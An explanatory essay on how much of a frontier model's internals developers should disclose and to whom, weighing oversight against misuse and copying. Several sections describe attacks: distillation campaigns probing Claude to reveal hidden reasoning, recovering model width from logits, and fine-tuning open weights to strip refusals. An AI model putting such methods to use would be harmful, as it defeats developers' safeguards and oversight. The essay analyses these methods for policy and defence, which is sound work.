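# How much of a frontier AI model's internals should be disclosed, and to whom

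## What a model's internals are and who might receive them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models. They keep most of what they know about them private, including the numbers that make up each model, the data it learned from, the results of its safety tests, and how their own staff use it at work. Outsiders need some of this information to check whether a company's safety claims are true, but some of the same information would help criminals misuse the model or competitors copy it. AI researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about how much developers should disclose and to whom.

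How much to disclose depends on the item and the recipient, because people want internals for different reasons. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, gives the example of a researcher who suspects unlawful discrimination and may need only a system's inputs and outputs. An auditor assessing what a thief could do with a stolen model needs far more. One organisation told the agency that such an auditor should have the same access as the thief would.

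In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build with it and 56 who work on AI policy. Only 28% of the users thought current transparency practices met their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policy workers. The questions were mostly about things like source citations, privacy policies and audits, so the results are only loosely relevant to deep technical internals.

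### The internals

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists more than thirty kinds of information that an auditor might use, from output scores to casual conversations with employees. Most concern the model itself, how it was made and tested, or how it is used inside the company.

A model consists of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and an architecture, the plan by which a computer combines those numbers with an input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model. While it processes a text, the model computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. It then produces a raw score, called a logit, for each word or piece of a word that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities, p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>), and the program uses these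 to pick the next word. Many current models also write a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer. Developers often hide this text from users or show only a summary. Evaluators want the original because it can help them tell whether a model that failed a dangerous task was unable to do it or declined to, as *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out.

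The records of how a model was made include its training data and the rules for filtering that data, which an evaluator can use to guess what dangerous subjects the model has learned. Other records are the training code and the reinforcement-learning environments, which are automatically scored tasks on which the model improves by trial and error. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model from various points in training. An outsider can use a series of checkpoints to find out when an ability or an unwanted behavior first appeared.

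Test results mean little without the prompts, number of tries, scoring rules and transcripts behind them. Developers run many of their tests on a helpful-only model, a version they have trained to answer any request, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Developers also have the settings of their safeguards, such as the classifiers (smaller programs that screen inputs and outputs) and the thresholds at which these block a request. Both evaluators and attackers can use those settings to look for gaps.

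Finally there is internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, for research and operations. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, would have companies report what tasks they give these models, how long the models run without human steering, what permissions they have, how staff monitor them and what incidents have occurred. If a company will answer only a few questions, the paper suggests four:

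- Which worrying behaviours does it watch for, and what will it do on seeing one?
- How far do its internal models surpass its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to them?
- What share of changes to its training pipeline does a human expert review?

A person could hold a complete copy of the weights and still be unable to answer any of these.

### Disclosure, access and release

A developer discloses when it states a fact about a model, such as its number of parameters (individual weights). It grants access when it keeps the model on its own servers and lets somebody use or inspect it under conditions. *Structured access* is the usual name for an arrangement in which the developer can set rules, monitor use and revoke permission, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it. A developer releases an item when it gives a copy to anyone who wants one.

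Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The word "open" can refer to several of these levels. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes models whose weights anyone may download from fully open models, whose training data and code are also public. Not everyone can run a released model themselves. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on-site took at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, at an upfront cost of about $200,000, although smaller models run on a personal computer and anyone with money can rent hardware.

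Disclosures such as a published summary of training data, logits served over an interface, and downloadable weights differ considerably in whether the developer can undo them, whether the recipient can copy what it gets, and whether anyone can monitor what the recipient does with it.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a **training-data summary** so that people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, can enforce their rights. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared a day before that model reached the EU market. For the amount of text, OpenAI ticked the highest box on the official template, "More than 10 trillion tokens" (tokens are the words and pieces of words mentioned above). It named one large public dataset, Common Crawl. Under the heading for the most relevant domain names, it listed only types of site, such as patent repositories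 and government resources. OpenAI cannot take these facts back, anyone can copy them, and nobody can see who uses them or for what. This has very little effect because the facts are so coarse that a newspaper publisher, for example, cannot learn from them whether its own articles are in the data.

**Logits over an interface** let an evaluator detect rare behavior with far fewer queries than text alone. If a model begins a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who sees only text could ask 10,000 times and still have a 37% chance of never seeing it, whereas the logits show the probability after a single query. The developer can log every query and close the interface at any time, but it cannot retrieve the logits it has already sent, and these can reveal the model's width. In a typical language model, the last step multiplies an internal list of, say, 10,000 numbers by a fixed table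 to produce a much longer list of logits. The width is the length of that internal list. Logits from different queries vary in only 10,000 independent directions, so someone who collects enough of them can recover the width with linear algebra. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues cite this kind of reverse-engineering, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described in 2024, as a security risk of giving evaluators logits. A company could reduce the risk by limiting the number of queries or rounding the logits, though either would give the evaluator less information.

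Once a developer releases **downloadable weights**, it cannot delete other people's copies, even if it takes down its download page. Recipients can copy the file without limit, retrain the model on any data they like, and run it on hardware that no one else observes. They can also study every activation and logit, which makes released weights very useful to researchers.

All three questions have the same bad answers for the summary and the weights, and better answers only for the logits. The questions measure how long a mistake would last and how hard it would be to notice. How bad the mistake would be depends on what the recipient can do with the item, which is why nobody worries about publishing a vague paragraph, even though it is as irreversible as publishing a model.

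### The recipients

The public is the widest recipient and the least selective, since anything on a website reaches competitors and criminals along with everyone else. Narrower groups include:

- **users and customers**, some of whom a developer may vet, checking who they are and what they want before it opens riskier functions to them;
- **downstream providers**, the companies that build products on top of a model;
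- **researchers** at universities and non-profit organisations;
- **external evaluators and auditors**, who test the models or examine the safety claims of a developer they do not work for, sometimes as embedded evaluators inside the company;
- **governments**, both through testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and through regulators such as the EU's AI Office.

NTIA would add affected groups such as workers and unions. Insurers and investors also have a stake, but they mostly need an auditor's conclusions rather than the raw material.

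A developer can give each recipient a different amount of detail about the same fact, and European rules already work this way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code by which companies can show that they comply with the AI Act. Its *Model Documentation Form* marks, line by line, who may see what. Together with the public summary of training data, it produces this pattern:

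| Fact | Public | Downstream providers | National authorities | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | a broad bracket | the public bracket | one significant figure | two significant figures |
| Number of parameters | not required | a range | a range | two significant figures |
| Computation used in training | not required | not required | order of magnitude | two significant figures |

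The authorities get their figures only on request, and the AI Office has to state a legal basis and a purpose when it asks. Everyone who receives information from the form must keep it confidential.

Several proposals follow the same logic. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that companies at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul committed to public transparency and to sharing more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. For internal deployment, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues want the public to receive high-level summaries, and regulators and trusted third parties to receive the sensitive details. The difficulty with every such scheme is that the public has to rely on the people who saw the details.

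### What makes oversight meaningful

Whether that reliance is reasonable depends on what the people with access can do. Oversight is meaningful if it can reveal that a safety claim is false and bring about a response, which requires five things.

The overseers need relevant evidence, meaning evidence that would be different if the claim were false. A company's own report often doesn't provide this. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues concede that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models in the reports they propose if no outsider can check them. They think the incentive to mislead is weak because a written record can embarrass a company later, but that is true only if someone eventually discovers that the report was misleading.

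The overseers also need **competence**. Smith and colleagues note that disclosure supports accountability only where an audience can engage critically with it. Few people can judge whether a test for bioweapons knowledge was good.

Auditors need independence from the developer. Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose their financial ties and to observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and industry.

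Evaluators need **freedom to report**. According to the same paper, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. Telling the company about a problem has some value, but an evaluator who is barred from telling anyone else is not providing oversight.

Someone must also be able to act, such as a board that can delay a launch or a regulator that can impose a fine.

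In practice, a disclosure can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Downloadable weights do well on the first four because thousands of competent strangers can examine the model and publish whatever they find. But if they find something terrible, no one can recall the weights. A confidential report to a regulator has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, since the regulator has the power to act but may have nobody who can tell whether the report is right.

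### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

The modern argument began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs and whose 1.5 billion parameters would now seem tiny. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said that it would withhold the full weights, the dataset and the training code for fear that people would use them to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped mainly to gain time for a discussion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, replied that the release strategy could have been much better, whether or not OpenAI was right to hold the model back.

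OpenAI then carried out a *staged release*, in which a developer publishes successively larger versions and studies the effects of each. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), it released a model of 355 million parameters in May and one of 774 million in August. Selected partners received the larger versions early. Partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text on a ten-point scale. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model, and it published the weights in November. Another partner had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That finding offers limited reassurance, because nobody can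 watch what people do with downloaded weights, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

Throughout this episode OpenAI was open about what it was withholding. It also published GPT-2's size and how it had chosen the 8 million web pages used to train the model. Four years later, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training computation, dataset or training method. Stanford CRFM (2024), a research centre that grades developers on transparency, therefore gave GPT-4 a zero on disclosure of data size.

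OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding details, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It said it planned to share more with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh these reasons against the scientific value of transparency. It did not say which reason applied to which detail, so a reader of the report cannot tell whether OpenAI kept the size of the dataset secret for safety or for competitive reasons.

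## What disclosure can cost through misuse and copying

Competition and safety, the two reasons OpenAI gave for saying so little about GPT-4, both lead to the same argument for secrecy. It has four premises:

1. The item would make somebody better able to do harm or to copy the model.
2. That person would get hold of it.
3. They could not get the same help elsewhere about as cheaply.
4. The loss would outweigh what overseers would learn from the item.

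All four have to be true. The first alone establishes very little, because almost anything about a model is of some use to somebody. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on consultations with 39 experts to match the internals of closed models with the threats they might enable. Logits and reasoning text could help somebody imitate a model. System prompts, the standing instructions that a developer puts before each conversation, could help somebody get round its safeguards. The list also includes the power and cooling specifications of a data centre. The researchers, whose project Google supported, call this mapping illustrative and concede that some of the threats are hypothetical. It shows that each item might contribute to some harm, but doesn't measure how much. Weights would help a criminal or a competitor a great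 deal, while it is hard to see what either would do with the share of training-code changes that a human expert reviews.

Whether the second premise is true depends on who receives the information. It is true of anything published, but a regulator's confidential file reaches a criminal only if somebody leaks or steals it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even when a model stays on company servers, people can use ordinary customer access to infer characteristics of it, extract some of its training data and copy its abilities.

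### Marginal risk

The third premise is about marginal risk, the risk a disclosure adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed the idea for models with downloadable weights. If such a model gives accurate facts about a dangerous virus, and the same facts are on Wikipedia, the model has added little. They would have anyone who claims that open weights are dangerous do six things:

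- name the threat and the likely attacker;
- estimate the risk that exists already;
- describe the existing defences;
- give evidence of the added risk;
- consider how easily defenders could respond to it;
- state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

They then checked seven studies of different misuses, such as phishing and bioweapons, and found six incomplete. Those six may still be right about the danger, but on their own they don't show that open weights increase it.

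The same researchers judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce, ran on ordinary laptops and had already led to several incidents.

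The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024 and depends on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption now looks weak. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents kept rebuilding its malware until security products stopped detecting it. The group was using Claude, Anthropic's closed model, so the case is stronger evidence about AI in general than about open weights, but it shows that estimates of marginal risk go out of date.

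They can also go out of date in the other direction. Once one company has released a capable model, a second company adds little risk by releasing a similar one. But a long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could add up to a large increase in risk that no single assessment would catch. Kapoor and colleagues also note that their framework doesn't cover risks nobody has thought of and has no way of weighing risks against benefits. The second limit leaves the fourth premise open.

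The idea applies to any of a model's internals, not just its weights. For each one, we can ask how much a determined person could get from a closed model anyway, which in practice is a lot.

### Distillation and the hidden chain of thought

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that it acquires some of the teacher's abilities. In the simplest version, somebody collects the teacher's answers to many prompts and adjusts the student's weights to make those answers more probable. This training reduces −Σ<sub>t</sub> log q(y<sub>t</sub>), where q(y<sub>t</sub>) is the probability the student gives to the t-th token of the teacher's answer. Somebody who has the teacher's logits can instead reduce −Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>t,i</sub> log q<sub>t,i</sub>, where p<sub>t,i</sub> and q<sub>t,i</sub> are the probabilities the teacher and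 student give to token i at step t. Logits are therefore more useful to a copier than text, because they show how the teacher rated each of perhaps 100,000 possible tokens at every step, while text shows only which token was chosen.

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. They object when competitors do it to them without permission.

Reasoning text is especially useful for this purpose. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, which teaches the student almost nothing about how to reach it, while the chain of thought contains the steps. Developers therefore hide the chain of thought or show a summary, and Anthropic gives this as a reason for summarising Claude's reasoning.

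Public accusations began in January 2025, when OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled its models. A year later Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published numbers: three Chinese companies had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during one of these campaigns, the company responsible, MiniMax, redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In September Anthropic reported campaigns by seven companies. These are the exchanges it attributed to each, where it gave a figure:

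| Company | February 2026 report | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 in 20 days |

The periods differ, and Anthropic may have become better at spotting the traffic, so the table doesn't give a rate of growth. Several campaigns tried to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. One company sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, to see which would get Claude to reveal it. Most failed, and the company built a larger campaign on the ones that worked. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reported in September that OpenAI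 had disrupted a coordinated campaign against its own reasoning models.

These figures come from companies with an interest in the matter. OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for parts of the campaign against it, but Johnson noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's Commerce Ministry called the American allegations groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique that US companies also use.

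The ministry was responding to a joint advisory from three US government agencies. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies were careless with at least one detail, since their list of models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The basic claim is still hard to dismiss, because Anthropic says that it traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and that other companies saw some of the same actors on their platforms.

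How much ability the copiers gained is less clear. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came close to the leading Western models on popular benchmarks. However, The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that it lagged far behind them in a UK hacking test, and suggested that the gap might be a sign of distillation. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought that distillation from Claude was clearly part of the explanation but "nothing close to the whole story". One reason for a developer to avoid distillation altogether, according to Microsoft AI (2026), is that a model that acquires its intelligence by imitation is harder to steer.

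For the chain of thought, the first two premises hold if the recipient is the general public, but the third holds only in part. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market in which Chinese customers buy access to Claude at 70 to 90 percent below the official price, partly because resellers also sell logs of the customers' conversations to companies that train models. Uren expects this market to adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban. Hiding the reasoning makes copying more expensive, as the failed requests show, but it also withholds the reasoning from honest researchers, most of whom won't buy it on a grey market.

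The argument is much weaker when the recipient is an external evaluator. An evaluator might need the raw reasoning from a few thousand test runs, while the copiers collected millions of exchanges. A developer can give the evaluator what it needs, cap the volume, and lose very little.

### Reading a model's width from its outputs

Until early 2024, OpenAI and Google let customers see the probabilities of the few most likely next tokens and adjust the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that customers could combine these two features to reconstruct a complete list of logits.

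A model's lists of logits reveal its width, h, because they vary in only h independent directions. Each list is a product Wg, where g is the model's last internal list of h numbers and W is the fixed table that turns g into logits. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, the number of independent directions rose with each query and stopped at 2,048.

With more queries, Carlini and colleagues could recover the table W itself, except for an unknown h × h matrix that scrambles its columns. For two old OpenAI models, ada and babbage, this cost less than $20 and showed that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI had never confirmed. For one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the width, for under $200, and estimated that recovering the whole table would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had agreed to the experiment, confirmed the width and asked the researchers not to publish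 it. The researchers also deleted the data. Both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

A thief would have gained little. A model's width gives a rough idea of its total size, which a competitor might like to know. But one layer can't be run as a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the next layer and "no immediate practical consequences" of learning this one. The first premise is therefore only barely true here. The distillation argument is a better reason for a developer to refuse logits to an evaluator, but a limit on queries largely answers it.

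### Recipes and ideas

A short description of how to train a model can be worth more than the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights take up over a terabyte even at four bits each. A thief who steals weights like these gets one model, which will be out of date within months, but a thief who learns the training method can also use it to train later models, at whatever scale they can afford.

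Moonshot has published work on K3, and according to The Decoder, the company claims that its new architecture delivers 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of computation. If this means that a developer can get the same result with 40% of the computation, a rival about to spend $500 million on a training run could save $300 million by reading a technical report. A competitor could also avoid a very expensive experiment by reading a single sentence saying that a promising idea did not work at large scale.

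Hurel and colleagues call this threat *capability reconstruction*, in which an adversary learns enough about the training methods, data and alignment techniques to build a similar model. Their main example is a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software in the company's AI data centres. They acknowledge that public details don't show whether anyone replicated a model as a result.

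Publishing the training recipe for a frontier model mostly helps competitors, because only a few companies and governments have the chips, data and engineers to follow it. The criminals the public worries about would gain much more from the finished weights.

### Trade secrets and public danger

It therefore helps to ask who would be harmed if an item leaked. Goyal and colleagues observe that companies resist giving auditors access because of trade secrets and privacy. Both are real interests, but the loss of a trade secret may harm only the company.

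Disclosure can sometimes cause both commercial loss and public danger. The weights of a model that could help someone build a weapon are both very valuable and very dangerous. Anthropic argues that distillation also carries both risks, because the student model picks up the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. It says that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion and gives no figures for it, but one recent case is consistent with it. The company says that Zhipu targeted the hacking abilities of leading American models before releasing its own GLM-5.3. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic later warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, at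 hacking. Nobody outside Zhipu knows how much of that ability came from distillation.

In other cases, disclosure harms only the developer. A model's width, the size of its dataset and the cost of its training run are useful to rivals but of almost no use to criminals. Listing the books in the training data might lead their authors to sue the developer, but it would hardly endanger the public.

Other items are dangerous but have little commercial value to a competitor, such as a prompt that reliably defeats a model's refusals or a transcript in which a helpful-only model correctly answers a question about making a weapon. Publishing them could get people killed. The case for secrecy from the public is strongest for items like these.

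The fourth premise looks different in each case. If the only loss is commercial, a duty of confidentiality prevents most of it, because a regulator can learn the size of a dataset without telling the developer's rivals. If disclosure would endanger the public, fewer people should see the item, but they should probably include the government scientists who test models for that danger. Neither reason justifies keeping an item from everybody, and a developer that wants to withhold something ought to say which reason it has.

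One can object that commercial secrecy also serves the public, because companies will invest less in models that rivals can copy cheaply. Anthropic adds that distillation undermines American export controls on advanced chips. Both points are reasons to keep trade secrets from competitors, but not from an auditor bound to confidentiality.

### The details of safeguards

The argument for secrecy also applies to safeguards. If a developer publishes the exact score at which a classifier blocks a request, attackers can try to write requests that score just below it. Publishing the classifier would be worse, because attackers could then test millions of phrasings on their own computers without the developer seeing any of the failed attempts.

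Security engineers have long argued against relying on secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designers who depend on secrecy tend to build weak systems, because only their enemies are looking hard for flaws. Carlini and colleagues made a similar point about their attack on logits, which existed "whether or not we report on it"; another team independently discovered the same weakness at about the same time. Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies first and published once defences were in place. Anthropic no longer considers "security through obscurity" viable for ordinary computer systems, since AI helps attackers make sense of even the most unusual set-up.

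The comparison with ciphers is imperfect, because a cipher's owner can change the key in a moment, whereas a classifier has no key, always lets some bad requests through, and may need retraining to close a gap. Keeping its exact settings secret gives the developer more time to close gaps and forces attackers to experiment where somebody can watch them. That is a decent reason to withhold the settings from the public, but a poor reason to withhold a safeguard's general design, known limits or test results.

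Anthropic has published a limit of this kind. It designed its biological classifier to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, and the classifier did little to impede research on new toxins, which could lead to medicines or poisons. The company concluded that it could safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to trusted users. An attacker could have found the gap by asking a few questions, but legislators, who could not easily have found it themselves, now know that a classifier alone is not enough.

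Attackers do find out which models have weaker safeguards. Zhipu's staff gave up on copying the hacking abilities of Claude Fable because its safeguards were spoiling the results. According to Anthropic, they then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, specifically because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. A business choosing between the same models would have had trouble making that comparison, since sending thousands of hostile requests would likely get its account banned.

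## Releasing the weights to everyone

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody can run the model without the developer's servers, so the developer can no longer limit how many outputs an evaluator collects, close a suspicious customer's account, or keep a classifier's settings secret. Moonshot and Zhipu publish the weights of their best models anyway, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of theirs private.

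### What a download contains

Anyone who downloads a model can run, retrain or study it without the developer's permission. Some licences set conditions, but these only deter people who worry about being sued. Moonshot, for example, published Kimi K3 under a restrictive licence, according to the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

The download usually leaves out the training data, the training code and the developer's test records. Moonshot gave no information about training data or computation when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noted in *Deep Ignorance* that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material out of their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. A researcher can use the weights to test what a model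 knows about viruses, but not to work out which documents the developer removed.

### The case for release

Some research requires reading or changing a model's activations, which an ordinary customer interface doesn't allow. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts enabling such research among the main benefits of open weights. (The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Zhipu, which has an obvious interest in the matter.) The best reply is that a developer could let researchers do the same work on its own servers. That would answer most of the argument if developers offered such access widely, but researchers would still need permission from the company whose claims they want to check. Another objection is that findings about an open model such as Kimi may not apply to a closed one such as Claude. Still,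 auditors of closed models use many methods that researchers first developed on open ones.

Open weights also make users less dependent on one company. A hospital can keep patient records on site, and a business can go on using a model after its maker raises the price or withdraws it. Users gain less independence with the largest models. Forkast reports that Kimi K3's files total 1.4 terabytes, so a user would need eighteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. Most users will therefore rent the model from a hosting company. They can switch hosts, but they still depend on Moonshot for the next version.

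Decent evidence supports the argument from competition. Fortune (2026) reported that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, that DoorDash gives Kimi lower-level work, and that the AI company Thinking Machines used it to generate early training data for a new model. Moonshot charges half as much for K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A company could sell a closed model just as cheaply, but it would be free to raise the price later, whereas other hosts can undercut Moonshot with its own model.

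The remaining argument for release is reproducibility. A company may replace a hosted model before other scientists can repeat an experiment on it, while a saved copy of the weights stays the same. Having the weights only helps scientists repeat experiments on the finished model. Tse and colleagues concede that nobody can reproduce the training itself without the data and code.

### The case against release

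The most basic objection is that a release is permanent. The developer can't recall the copies or force anybody to install a corrected version, so a flaw in a popular model may persist in thousands of products. Defenders of open weights reply that models age quickly, and nobody now worries about GPT-2. But a model ages only in comparison with newer models, and any correct instructions it gives for growing a virus will still be correct in ten years.

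The developer also can't see what people do with the model. Companies don't see everything that happens on their own servers either; Anthropic, for example, found 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But even imperfect monitoring is useful. Because a Russian espionage group was using Claude, Anthropic could describe how the group rebuilt its malware. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, no company would have had logs of what it did. Tse and colleagues point out that misusing the very largest open models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so the risk lies mainly with well-resourced groups. They say this is only partly reassuring, because one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else.

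Finally, people can remove the safeguards by *fine-tuning* the model, which means adjusting its weights with a short additional round of training. Removing a model's tendency to refuse requests this way can take far fewer resources than the developer used to instill it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated some of the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Honest users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for their own work.

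Users can also get around the safeguards on closed models, with clever prompts or, at some companies, by fine-tuning the model. A better argument for releasing the weights is that losing the safeguards doesn't matter if the model isn't dangerous without them. A developer can check this before release by removing the safeguards itself and testing the model.

### From the NTIA's report to gpt-oss

In October 2023 President Biden asked the NTIA to study the risks and benefits of open weights. In July 2024 the agency concluded that the evidence didn't justify restricting them. It recommended that the government collect and regularly evaluate evidence about the risks, and be ready to act if the situation changed. The Trump administration was more enthusiastic about open weights, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models but left the decision to each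 developer.

Two weeks later OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first language model with open weights since GPT-2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before the release. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger version to the level that OpenAI calls High in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

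In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss as an attacker might. They imagined a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without damaging its other abilities. Then they trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser. In one set of these problems, it had to find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory procedures. They trained a second version on 264 hacking puzzles.

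In biology, most of the improvement came from adding the browser and removing refusals. The biology version scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, on one of four tests and lower on the other three. On further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. The hacking version barely improved. It failed every exercise on a simulated computer network unless the researchers gave it hints, mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or stopped too early. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that neither version had reached High.

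This was a much better test than the usual one, in which a developer counts how often the released model refuses. The comparison with other open models was also cautious, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models to do harm and so probably underestimated what an attacker could already get from them. Other limitations could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The biggest limitation is that OpenAI could test only the fine-tuning methods and tools available in August 2025, while attackers can try later ones on the same weights indefinitely.

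METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method before the release. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether releasing the model was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned a test of spotting errors in laboratory procedures, because that test might decide whether a model counted as High now that o3 had beaten human experts on the other three biology tests. OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had produced inflated scores and reran it on every model.

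OpenAI counted nine of the recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR was satisfied on five of the six urgent ones. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI first answered that it makes this judgement holistically, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", which it didn't reveal. Anyone can download gpt-oss and repeat many of the tests, but without those thresholds, people outside OpenAI can't tell what score would have stopped the release.

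### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If fine-tuning can recover dangerous knowledge that a model was trained to refuse to share, a developer might do better to train a model that never learned it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might relate to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless flagged documents in the last phase of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

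The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text removed from their training data. The models still resisted the attack after 10,000 training steps, while safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred.

10,000 steps isn't many, and O'Brien and colleagues themselves ask whether it is enough. The attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which would cost perhaps a hundred dollars to rent. They think good training material would be harder for an attacker to get, since the dataset they used had cost its makers over $200,000. Filtering also fails if the attacker supplies the missing facts. When the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. An additional safeguard blocked this, but no defence worked against fine-tuning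 and supplied text together.

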